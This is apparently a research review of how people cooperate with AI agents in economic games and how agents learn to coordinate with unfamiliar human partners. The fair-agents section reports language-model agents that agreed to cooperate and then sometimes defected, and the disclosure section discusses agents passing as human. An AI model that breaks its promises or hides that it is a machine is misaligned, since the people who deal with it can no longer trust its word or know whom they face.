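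It is less clear why senders trusted the machine in one experiment and not in the other. The 2021 instructions may have encouraged trust by comparing the AI agent's reasoning with that of humans, but participants in the follow-up who read nothing about its reasoning didn't expect less cooperation from it either. Dvorak and colleagues named a real product that many participants already had opinions about. They also asked most people for two answers side by side, which may have suggested that the answers should differ.

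The wider literature gives more support to exploitation. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies of people paired with either a person or an artificial agent that performed equally well. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

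| Response to an agent, compared with a person | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral engagement, including guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Trust measured by what people say | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Trust measured by behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |

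If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.65 means that a typical person paired with an agent is less prosocial than about three quarters of the people paired with a human. Trusting behaviour hardly changes on average, and the trust data are about 13 times more likely if there is no difference than if there is one. The 12-point drop among Dvorak and colleagues' senders is equivalent to a g of about −0.26, well outside the range for the average. However, the results on trust varied more from study to study than chance would explain, so people may well distrust some machines in some settings.

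The small figure for strategic choices is harder to reconcile with a penalty of 7 or 13 points in the prisoner's dilemma. This category combines many kinds of game, and a machine partner may shift people's choices in different directions depending on the game, as Chicken and the stag hunt illustrate. The figure for prosocial behaviour rests on only nine studies. Zhou and colleagues also counted some systems as agents even though a hidden person operated them, and the studies they pooled had all appeared by 2024, before the ChatGPT experiment.

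### Guilt, and a comparison with Japan

If people exploit machines because they don't feel guilty, those who feel less guilt should exploit more. The trust game is an imperfect test of this, because a sender may trust only in the hope of getting 70 points instead of 30, and the receiver may not feel she owes him anything for that. Deroy and colleagues therefore designed a game in which the partner's cooperation has to be a kindness. The first player can end the game or continue. If she continues, the second player can take a safe payoff or hand the decision back to her, in which case he risks a loss and can't earn more. The first player then chooses between two stars each and four for herself. Each star is worth 50 cents.

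Of the first players who reached this last decision, 43 per cent split the stars evenly with a kind person and 22 per cent with a kind AI agent. Those who took everything reported much less guilt when they took it from the AI agent. A failure to expect kindness from machines probably doesn't explain why people exploit them, because 91 per cent had continued at the first step, which made sense only if they expected the agent to be kind. But the groups had only about 50 people each, and the question about guilt came after the decision. People who have just taken everything may persuade themselves not to feel guilty.

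Karpus, Shirai and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Japan in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. They translated the instructions for the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma into Japanese, recruited 600 people online in the summer of 2021, and compared them with the 604 Americans who played these games in the original experiments. In the trust game, 66 per cent of Japanese receivers repaid a person's trust and 56 per cent repaid an AI agent's. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41 per cent cooperated with a person and 42 per cent with an AI agent.

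Guilt also differed between the two countries. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner rated their guilt at 1.5 on average when the partner was a person and 0.7 when it was an AI agent. In Japan, the average for exploiting an AI agent was 2.5, and the average for exploiting a person was similar. These ratings fit the guilt explanation. Nobody in either country received the AI agent's points. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues described earlier, Americans would give up almost nothing for a machine whose earnings no person received. If the Japanese figures hold up, this indifference isn't universal.

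The findings about Japan may not hold up entirely. Karpus and colleagues had predicted exploitation there as well, perhaps in a weaker form, and their sample was too small to rule it out. When they combined the receivers in the trust game with the players of the prisoner's dilemma who expected cooperation, 69 per cent cooperated with people and 61 per cent with AI agents. A study like theirs has a 23 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of that size. The evidence that Japan differs from the United States is better, but it comes from the trust game, and the difference in the prisoner's dilemma could be due to chance.

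The comparison also does not show that guilt causes the restraint. Karpus and colleagues mention surveys in which more people in Japan than in the United States believed that robots can feel emotions. But they also suggest that Japanese participants may care more about their reputation, even in front of a machine, or may be more likely to imagine a person who stands to lose. They use "culture" to mean only country of residence, and countries also differ in language and in economic and political circumstances. A better test would change how much guilt people expect to feel, for instance by telling some of them that the machine has no feelings, and then measure whether they exploit it more.

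### The missing threat of retaliation

The lack of a threat of retaliation from machines can't be the main cause of the penalty, because the gaps among receivers and in the kindness game arose in single anonymous games, where a human partner can't retaliate either. Habit might still play a part, if people carry a fear of angering others from daily life into these games. A driver who cuts in front of another car, for example, risks an angry look or a blast of the horn, and may expect neither from a car without a driver.

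When the same players meet repeatedly, retaliation could further reduce cooperation with machines. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) ran single and repeated games in a laboratory, with an artificial agent that acted as a human would and on behalf of a human. In single prisoner's dilemmas, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person. When the same pair played for a fixed number of rounds, people were less likely to cooperate with the agent. Participants who expected cooperation were more likely to exploit an artificial agent than a human partner.

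This separates exploitation from distrust in repeated play, as Deroy and colleagues had done for single encounters, but it leaves open whether people exploit machines because they feel less guilt or because they fear retaliation less. Someone may expect a machine to cooperate in this round and to keep cooperating after a betrayal. That would explain why the penalty appears only in the repeated game, where a human partner can retaliate. But a participant who took the description of the agent seriously should have expected it to respond to betrayal as a human would. It is also unclear why there was no gap in single games, since Deroy and colleagues did find one. Money may be part of the reason, because here a person stood to lose from a defection.

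There is some indirect evidence against the retaliation explanation. The threat of retaliation matters more when another round is likely, so if people thought that machines didn't retaliate, the gap in cooperation between human and machine partners should grow with the probability that the game continues. In the experiment by Blonski and colleagues described earlier, the gap between human partners and the program that copied human play didn't grow steadily as that probability rose. But participants may have expected this program to retaliate because it imitated people.

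People also respond less reliably than theory assumes when they know that retaliation is certain. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer and told them that it followed grim trigger, which defects in every round after the other player's first defection. Participants therefore knew how their partner would play and had no reason to be generous. Even so, only 1 to 3 per cent played exactly as rational choice predicts, and only 3 to 8 per cent did so at least 95 per cent of the time. Convincing people that a machine will retaliate may therefore change their behaviour less than the payoffs would suggest. A direct test would pair people with machines that differ only in whether they retaliate, tell participants which kind they face, and repeat this with human partners who have committed to one rule or the other.

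### When the penalty appears, shrinks or vanishes

The penalty can disappear in a group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had groups of three people and one program play ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player got 100 tokens a round, and the pot grew by half and was then divided equally. Some groups read that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The program gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average, and participants weren't told which strategy it used.

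Contributions followed the same course whether or not the group was labelled as including an AI, falling from about 40–50 tokens at the start to 30–40 at the end. Mutzner and colleagues had predicted lower contributions in groups with an AI. The estimated effect of the AI label was −0.4 tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −3.75 to 2.95. People gave more after rounds in which the others had given more. The researchers conclude that participants responded to how the group behaved, whatever the label. They call this "bounded normative equivalence", meaning that the same norms of cooperation operated in both kinds of group, at least under the conditions they tested.

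Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the AI had contributed. Their contributions didn't differ significantly whether it gave everything or nothing, and people who don't respond to a player's actions are unlikely to respond to its label. The game also gave them no way to exploit the machine alone. Each token a participant kept reduced the payoffs of the machine and the two other people by 0.375 tokens each, so even someone with no scruples about exploiting machines had a reason to contribute for the sake of the humans. The result is therefore compatible with the guilt explanation. Mutzner and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which people who believed that all their partners were machines did cooperate less.

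The statistical results should also be read with some caution, because the test of whether the effect was smaller than 5 tokens in either direction wasn't part of the registered plan. The main model also treats the 236 participants as independent, although the people in each group had reacted to one another for ten rounds. Ignoring that dependence can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Even so, the label is unlikely to have a large effect in this setting.

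Uncertainty about the partner can remove the penalty in pairs too. In the ChatGPT experiment, participants who didn't know whether a person or the model was deciding behaved as they did towards people. The effect therefore depends on people knowing that they face a machine.

The penalty tends to be smaller when a person receives the machine's earnings, but it doesn't always disappear. It persisted in the repeated games of Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues and in all five games with ChatGPT. In one of the follow-ups to the 2021 experiments, the AI agent earned money for the institution it represented, and receivers in the trust game still exploited the agent. Perhaps an institution is too remote to arouse much sympathy.

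Nearly half of Dvorak and colleagues' participants had used ChatGPT before, but their experience didn't significantly reduce the losses from treating it differently from a person. Conversation may help more. In Anwar and Georgalos's *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played repeated games with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2, and cooperation started close to the level between people.

Similar average cooperation with humans and AI can also hide a penalty for AI partners. Bazazi et al. (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, gave human and AI partners gender labels. Mutzner and colleagues cite the experiment as finding no significant difference in overall cooperation with humans and AI. But according to a summary on Trinity College Dublin's *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it*, participants exploited AI agents labelled female more than they exploited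 women, and distrusted AI agents labelled male more than they distrusted men. Whether people distrust or exploit a machine may thus depend on details such as its gender label, and an experiment that describes the machine in only one way can't measure that effect.

People are likely to cooperate much less with a machine than with a person when they meet it only once, know it is a machine, expect it to give way, and can gain at its expense without hurting anyone they can see. An empty self-driving car on a narrow road nearly meets these conditions. If the car has a visible passenger, pushing past it delays that person, so the difference should be smaller. Karpus and colleagues leave open whether their findings from games carry over to roads, but predict that if they do, driverless taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York. A single anonymous game probably overstates how badly American drivers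 would treat these taxis, because the drivers see the same taxis every day and the next one may carry somebody they know.

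## What makes people trust an AI partner and cooperate with it?

Other drivers may treat a driverless taxi better when they can see a passenger, but its designer can't assume there will always be one. She can change how the taxi behaves and what it signals, and a city can fine drivers who cut it off. Drivers may also treat the taxi differently after encountering it a few hundred times. Researchers have tested a version of each remedy in games.

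*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that giving machines human-like faces and emotional expressions had little effect on cooperation in earlier studies. Feminine features such as long hair did raise cooperation in some studies, but using them relies on stereotypes. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the agent's aims instead of its appearance.

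### Fair agents and broken promises

Researchers gave a language model one of three personas. The cooperative agent aimed to help its human partner, and the selfish agent aimed to maximise its own payoff. The fair agent balanced its own payoff against the joint payoff, with slightly more weight on its own. The 1,152 participants played prisoner's dilemmas either with one of these agents or with other people, with a new partner in every round. Before choosing, the two players exchanged two rounds of messages. Everyone knew whether their partners were people or machines.

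People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people. The difference was roughly a tenth of a standard deviation (the typical spread between individuals) and could easily be due to chance. Cooperation was about half a standard deviation lower with cooperative agents and nearly one standard deviation lower with selfish agents.

As expected, people defected on selfish agents. They also cooperated less with cooperative agents than with human partners, even though they rated those agents as more trustworthy, likable and fair, so a lack of trust doesn't explain the difference. This fits the earlier finding by Deroy and colleagues that people take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate.

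The successful agents weren't fully honest, however. Fair agents reached agreements to cooperate more often than pairs of people did, but sometimes defected afterward. Cooperative agents reliably kept their promises. If they never broke one, the published effect sizes imply that fair agents broke about one promise in ten and selfish agents about seven in ten. Participants broke promises to agents more often than to people, but less often to fair agents than to cooperative or selfish ones.

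Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to these results in which human cooperation first rises and then falls as the agent breaks more promises. Judging by the coefficients, the peak appears to be at a breach rate of about 18 per cent. This is weak evidence that the breaches themselves helped, because breach rates were not assigned at random and the curve largely compares three personas that also differed in their aims and in what they wrote. A fair agent that kept every promise might have done just as well. A later version of the paper, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, drops "imperfectly" from its title but still reports the broken promises.

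Another possible explanation is what participants believed about each other. After the game, they estimated how often others in their treatment had cooperated, with a bonus for accuracy. Those who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates, higher even than those who had played with people. Among those who had played with cooperative agents, some expected other participants to reciprocate and some expected them to exploit the agent. These estimates predicted a person's own cooperation better than any rating of the partner did.

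Such a norm could matter here because people had a new partner in every round, so anyone who cooperated must have had a reason other than money. But participants gave their estimates after playing, so some estimates may have been a result of people's choices, not a cause.

### One conversation or many

Everyone in that experiment could talk to their partner, so it can't show how much talking contributes. Early evidence on this comes from *Cooperating with Machines* (2018), by Jacob Crandall, Rahwan and others. As Anwar and Georgalos recount, pre-programmed messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and an algorithm, raising it to about the level people reach with each other.

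A language model can go further and reply to whatever the other player writes. In 2026, Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people at two British university laboratories play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas each. Most knowingly played with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2, and a comparison group played with other people. In each group, the rules allowed no chat, one chat before each game, or a chat before every round.

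| Partner | Chat | Participants | Rounds in which the participant cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 54 | 49% |
| AI | Once before each game | 72 | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

Cooperation was a sensible choice even without a chat. In each round, each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator nothing. Each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, so opening with cooperation was the better choice if the partner had at least a 27 per cent chance of playing grim trigger (cooperating until the other player defects, then always defecting) and would otherwise always defect. In the group without chat, GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 98 per cent of games, but people did so in only 58 per cent. When cooperation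 broke down in that group, the person had nearly always defected first.

A single chat before each game changed this. Without it, an estimated 40 per cent of participants followed a strategy of always defecting, compared with 2 per cent with it. Anwar and Georgalos think talking helps players settle on the cooperative equilibrium, which exists even when they can't talk. That would also explain why talking wasn't enough in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where people readily agreed to cooperate and then broke their word. Those players never met the same partner twice, so there was no cooperative equilibrium.

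When people played with GPT-5.2, chatting before every round raised cooperation by only 0.6 percentage points over chatting once. An earlier experiment with the same payoffs found a gain of about 11 points when people played with each other. People can use later chats to repair a broken agreement, but GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so there may have been less to repair. The earlier experiment also showed players a false signal of their partner's move one time in ten, and such misunderstandings give people more to talk about.

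When they could chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 points more with the chatbot than with a person. The difference was borderline statistically significant and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. This is good evidence that people didn't cooperate much less with a machine in this setting, but it doesn't show that chatting was the reason, because no group played with people without chatting.

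The groups also played in different laboratories. Those who chatted with the AI were at Lancaster, while those who played without chat or with a person were at Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos don't expect this to matter, because the laboratories recruit similar students and used the same software. Differences between the students might explain a jump of 8 points but are unlikely to explain one of 35.

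People may cooperate with humans and AI at similar rates but use different strategies. With a human partner, an estimated 40 per cent of people played tit-for-tat, which starts with cooperation and then copies the partner's last move. With the AI, an estimated 40 per cent cooperated unconditionally and none played tit-for-tat. However, these strategies lead to different moves only after somebody has defected, and when the players chatted every round, only 16 per cent of rounds with the AI came after a defection. The estimates therefore can't reliably distinguish the two strategies.

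Anwar and Georgalos also checked whether players did what they had said they would. Players chatted before every round, and when they offered to cooperate if their partner did, they followed through 98 per cent of the time. Threats were less reliable. Of the 108 threats whose target then defected, players carried out only half.

The paper presents this as a finding about participants, but the figures combine both players' messages. By the published counts, people wrote only about 14 of the roughly 560 messages that contained a threat, so the chatbot must have made at least 94 of the 108 threats. So GPT-5.2 kept its promises to cooperate but often didn't carry out its threats. This leniency may have kept some partnerships going, but anyone who noticed it could have defected occasionally without losing much.

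### Rewards and punishments from other players

If people exploit machines because they face no consequences, sanctions should help. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, with 1,988 people in groups of four. Each group played 20 rounds of a public goods game in which the pot grew by 60 per cent before the players shared it equally.

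All the players were human, but in some groups everyone believed the other three were machines. Under five sets of rules, the researchers compared contributions in these groups with contributions in groups where everyone knew the others were human.

| What players could see and do after each round | Machine penalty in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See the group's total only | 2.4 to 4.0 |
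| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and give rewards | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions and do either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions in both kinds of group, but neither alone closed the gap between the groups. When both were available, there was no clear evidence of a gap.

Part of this apparent success may come from people cooperating less with each other. In groups that supposedly contained machines, having both tools raised contributions by 1.8 tokens compared with having only one. In groups that knew all their members were human, having both lowered contributions by 1 token, although this drop could be due to chance. If both estimates are accurate, the drop accounts for more than a third of the narrowing. Makovi and colleagues therefore recommend using only one tool in mixed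 populations where people can't tell who is a machine, probably rewards, because punishments cause friction.

Players used only 2 to 4 per cent of their opportunities to punish, whatever they believed about their partners. They gave rewards often, but less often to supposed machines than to known humans (47 and 73 per cent of opportunities, respectively, when only rewards were available).

The main clue to why combining rewards with punishment worked is what people did after receiving two or three rewards. Those who knew their partners were human kept their contributions steady, while those who thought their partners were machines gave less in the next round, as if testing whether they could earn the same rewards by giving less. This drop disappeared when punishment was also possible. Makovi and colleagues stress that they arrived at this explanation after looking at the data, so it needs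 to be tested in a new experiment.

In the groups that supposedly contained machines, each of the four players believed the other three were machines, so one player's low contribution could discourage three others who were already inclined to give less. The measured gap therefore reflects players' reactions to one another's low contributions as well as their attitudes to machines. In some extra groups playing under the first set of rules, participants believed that only one or two of the others were machines. These groups contributed as much as groups that knew they were all human, similar to what Mutzner and colleagues found in groups with one AI player.

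For these results to carry over, a real machine would also have to reward and punish about as people do. If it rewarded every contribution, however small, people would learn that they could safely give less.

### Learning which partner pays better

Outside the laboratory, people often choose whom to deal with and may learn from the results. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in three experiments with 975 people, reported in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*. They adapted the trust game so that two candidates competed to be chosen by each sender, called the selector.

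The selector had 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates, who then received 30. Before deciding, the selector could ask both candidates the same question and read their answers. Each candidate decided how many of the 30 points to return if chosen. The groups that included AI agents had five selectors, five human candidates and five AI candidates based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Players formed new trios each round and stayed anonymous, so selectors could learn about people or machines in general but not about any one candidate.

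The AI candidates were much better choices than the humans. In the first experiment they returned 19 points on average, compared with 11 for the humans, and they kept their promises more reliably. Their messages were also about two and a half times as long as the humans'. A selector who always picked the longer reply would have found an AI in 95 per cent of the rounds that included one. But when the experimenters didn't reveal which candidates were AIs, selectors picked humans and AIs about equally often.

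They had difficulty working out which results came from which kind of candidate. In a standard model of learning, a person corrects an expectation by a fraction α of the surprise:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (points returned − old expectation).

A selector with an α of 0.2 who expects 13 points and gets 19 will expect 14.2 next time. Jiang and colleagues also let each surprise change what the selector expected from the other kind of candidate, and this version of the model described people's beliefs well. A stingy human candidate lowered selectors' expectations of machines, and a generous machine raised their expectations of humans. On average, selectors underestimated what machines would return by 5.4 points and overestimated what humans would return by 1.4.

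In the second experiment, everyone knew that some candidates might be machines, but only some groups saw an icon showing which ones were. The table shows how often selectors chose each kind of candidate. In the remaining rounds, selectors kept their points.

| Condition | Chose a human | Chose an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Identity hidden, first experiment | 45% | 41% |
| Identity disclosed, first two rounds of ten | 53% | 36% |
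| Identity disclosed, second half of ten rounds | 39% | 54% |

Disclosure therefore hurt the AI candidates at first and helped them later. Even in the first two rounds, selectors expected at least as much from machines as from humans, so low expectations don't explain the AI candidates' poor start. Selectors seem to have preferred a human partner when returns were equal, and to have dropped this preference once they saw how much it reduced their returns.

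A third experiment, with 18 rounds, confirmed the reversal. This time the AI candidates also overtook the human ones when their identity was hidden, by 50 to 41 per cent in the second half. But selectors who couldn't see the icons increasingly stopped investing, while those who could see them switched to the AI candidates.

The human candidates did little to win selectors back. In the second experiment, those whose rivals were identified as machines even lowered their returns. They faced a social dilemma, because each could gain by returning less, but this hurt the reputation of all human candidates. In the longer experiment, the human candidates' earnings fell in the second half.

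What selectors learned depended on how generous the machines were. GPT-4o returned nearly two thirds of the points without being told to be generous, and five other leading language models behaved similarly under the same instructions. But a company that wants its agent to make money could tell it to return less, and selectors might then learn just as quickly to avoid it.

### The cost of disclosure

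In an earlier experiment, people did not become more willing to cooperate with a machine partner over time. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner, either a person or a learning algorithm called S++. The researchers told about half of the participants the truth about what their partner was and lied to the rest.

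S++ rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional defections and punished prolonged ones. Cooperation with S++ held steady over the 50 rounds, while cooperation between people declined. Participants who thought S++ was human cooperated with it more than they did with a real person. When they knew it was a machine, their cooperation was about 10 percentage points lower, which cancelled the advantage. By the end, participants who knew S++ was a machine cooperated with it as much as people cooperated with each other, but only because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

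The researchers truthfully told another 190 participants that their partner was a machine, and added that, according to the data, people did better when they treated it as if it were human. These participants behaved much like those who hadn't read this advice.

A company whose agent can pass for human therefore has a reason to let it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues consider whether people might accept this deception for the sake of smoother interactions. They compare it to orchestras holding auditions behind a screen so that a musician's sex can't sway the jury. People who deal with the machine would have to consent, because otherwise the deception would violate their autonomy and dignity. But a machine can't ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine, so people could consent only in advance, to a general policy of letting machines deceive them in certain situations.

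The researchers point out that the comparison with orchestras fails on fairness. An audition screen makes hiring fairer as well as better, but nobody owes fairness to a machine. Concealing that a partner is an AI therefore offers only a gain in efficiency, to be weighed against people's interest in knowing whom they are dealing with. The European Union has largely favoured disclosure, which Article 50 of its AI Act requires.

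Jiang and colleagues conclude that the long-term benefits of disclosure may outweigh its short-term drawbacks. In their first experiment, selectors in groups with hidden machines made the most profitable choice in 57 per cent of rounds, compared with 68 per cent in all-human groups, even though the machines were the more generous candidates. Hidden machines also led selectors to think too highly of the human candidates.

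Their results don't overturn the 2019 results, because the two games gave people different reasons to change their minds. A selector who overcame her reluctance to choose a machine earned about 8 more points per round, but in the prisoner's dilemma, learning that a machine cooperates may only encourage people to exploit it.

The machines also responded differently to disclosure. Jiang and colleagues prevented GPT-4o from learning during the game, so it stayed generous. S++ started with the payoff from joint cooperation as its target and lowered the target when it earned less. The lower the target, the less S++ did to establish cooperation. People defected more when they knew they were playing with a machine, so the target fell further in that condition. Because S++ was then doing less to establish cooperation, prejudice may not be the only reason those people's behavior failed to recover.

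Experience can raise cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when the machine keeps starting new games by cooperating. When Anwar and Georgalos's participants couldn't chat, both players cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds in the first three games and 52 per cent in the last three. Each game was against a new copy of GPT-5.2, which had no memory of earlier defections and nearly always cooperated first. Even 52 per cent is far below the rate seen from the start with a single conversation.

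People need not cooperate less with a machine than with a person when they are told it is a machine. The fair agents and the chatbot were both openly machines, and people cooperated with them about as much as with other people. But neither experiment included an agent that passed as human, which in 2019 received more cooperation than a human partner did. People may therefore have cooperated more with these agents if they had been deceived into thinking the agents were human.

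## Can an AI agent coordinate with a person it has never met?

Two people who meet in a narrow corridor both want to get past. Neither gains by blocking the other, yet they may step to the same side and bump into each other. Rewards and punishments are no help here, because the two already want the same result. What they lack is a shared convention, such as keeping left. Researchers call the task of playing well with an unfamiliar partner, without practising together first, zero-shot coordination. (Some use the term only for partners trained by the same method, and call the general case ad hoc teamwork.)

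### How an agent learns a private convention

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simple game. Two players who can't talk each pull one of ten identical levers. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. Two strangers can only guess, so they match one time in ten.

Suppose an agent learns the game by self-play, which means playing with a copy of itself and repeating whatever earns points. If both copies happen to pull the seventh lever early on, they get a point and pull it more often. By the end of training they always pull it and score 1. A second agent, trained in the same way, may settle on the third lever. When the two agents are paired, they score nothing, even though each plays perfectly with its own copy.

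Suppose one of the ten levers pays only 0.9 points and the others pay 1. A pair that has practised together should avoid the 0.9 lever, but it is the best choice for strangers because it is the only one that both can single out. If they each picked at random from the other nine, they would match one time in nine and average 0.11 points.

Self-play has nevertheless produced champions at chess and Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains that self-play works in these games because an agent only gains when its opponent plays worse than it expected, whereas an agent and its partner both lose when the partner does something the agent didn't expect.

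Many researchers study this problem with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They build five stacks in the right order, one for each colour, and can score up to 25 points. They can give a limited number of hints about the colours or numbers in a partner's hand, and three mistakes end the game. Hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that the newest card was playable, which no human would understand at once. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, reported that learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when they played together.

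### Training with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues tried to solve the problem by having the agent practise with a partner that behaved more like a person. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both cooks earn the same points.

The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to train a model that predicts what a person would do in a given situation, a method known as behaviour cloning. The agent then learned by trial and error to score well with this model as its partner. The researchers trained a second model on the other half to stand in for a new person in tests.

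In another test, 60 real people each played with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than agents trained with other AI agents in three of the kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. In some kitchens it even did better than pairs of people.

In one kitchen, the agents trained by self-play used only the top pot, so an agent would stand waiting for soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would only walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model could either lead or follow.

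Its advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the simulated person couldn't do. Some of the coordination in these experiments therefore came from the humans.

### Removing arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues used no human data. Their method, other-play, changes self-play so that the two copies of the agent can't rely on arbitrary conventions. In every training game, the program shuffles the lever labels separately for each copy, so one copy's seventh lever may be the other's third. An agent that always pulls "lever seven" now matches its copy only one time in nine. Both copies can still identify the 0.9 lever by its payoff, so the agent learns to pull it.

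Let J(a, b) be the average score when strategy a plays with strategy b. Self-play searches for the strategy π that maximizes J(π, π). Other-play searches for the one that maximizes the average of J(π, φ(π)) over random relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged. For "always pull lever seven", the self-play score is 1 and the other-play score is 0.11. For "always pull the 0.9 lever", both scores are 0.9.

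In Hanabi, the researchers shuffled the colours, since swapping red and blue changes nothing about the game. They also tried an extra training task, in which the agent had to predict whether each of its cards was playable. These are the average scores out of 25:

| Training | With a copy of itself | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.1 | 17.7 |
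| Other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Other-play with the extra task | 24.1 | 22.1 |

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Different people played the same 20 decks with each agent, and the other-play agent scored higher on 15 decks and lower on three.

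This self-play agent had averaged 21 points with agents that differed from it only in the random starting point of their training. An agent's high score with other agents can therefore be a poor guide to its score with people. The other-play agent also scored much lower with people than with agents trained like itself. Its score with people, 15.75 points, was only slightly above the roughly 15 that Hu and colleagues cite for an older, hand-coded program designed to play with people.

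Other-play leaves some conventions unsettled. Suppose two players face the same two levers twice and happen to match the first time. They can match again if both repeat their choice or both switch. Relabelling the levers doesn't turn one rule into the other, so one agent may learn to repeat and another to switch. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) prove that other-play isn't optimal because it can't reliably break ties between incompatible solutions. They add a tie-breaking rule that makes it optimal, but conclude that the problem must have been badly specified, since zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

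Human partners pose a further difficulty because people often coordinate through labels that mean something to them. For example, people who have lost a friend in New York can think of a famous place to meet. Other-play treats such labels as interchangeable, so it discards clues that a person would use.

### Practising with many partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) train an agent with partners that follow different conventions. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play, so each can settle on its own conventions. They save three versions of each agent, from the start, middle and end of its training, to represent beginners, average players and experts. A new agent then learns to play well with all 96 versions. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

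The unskilled partners were essential. When the researchers left out these earlier versions, the agent's average fell from 10.6 soups to 4.7 with a simulated human, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that moved at random.

In an experiment with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored higher than agents trained by self-play or with a human model, and people preferred it to both. The human model came from only five recorded games per kitchen, compared with about 16 in the earlier experiment, which may have disadvantaged that method. But Strouse and colleagues report that their human models performed about as well as the earlier ones, better in three kitchens and worse in two.

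Carroll and colleagues had considered whether their agent did well only because the human model's erratic behaviour exposed it to more situations, rather than because the model resembled people. They thought this unlikely, but if practising with varied agents works better than practising with a human model, variety may explain more of their agent's success than they supposed.

Training an agent with varied partners doesn't prepare it for everyone if all those partners want the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. A Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions to the tomatoes anyway, which made the soup worthless. None of its practice partners had preferred tomatoes, so it had never learned to accommodate such a preference.

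### Results since then

Later agents have improved on these methods in cooking games. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, one of them, CoMeDi, scored higher on average than an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes an agent called TALENTS, which models its partner's strategy and adapts to it. In a cooking-game experiment with 119 people, TALENTS achieved higher team scores than two other agents, including one trained against a varied population. The researchers slowed all three agents to human speed. Without this limit, a fast agent could raise the team's score just by doing more of the cooking itself.

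Another agent, PIP, tries to predict what its partner intends to do when neither can see the whole scene. In the 2026 experiment reported in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, 66 people each played with PIP and two other agents in random order. They scored highest with PIP and most often ranked it first. But like the TALENTS experiment, this one compared agents only with each other, so it doesn't show whether a person would have been a better partner.

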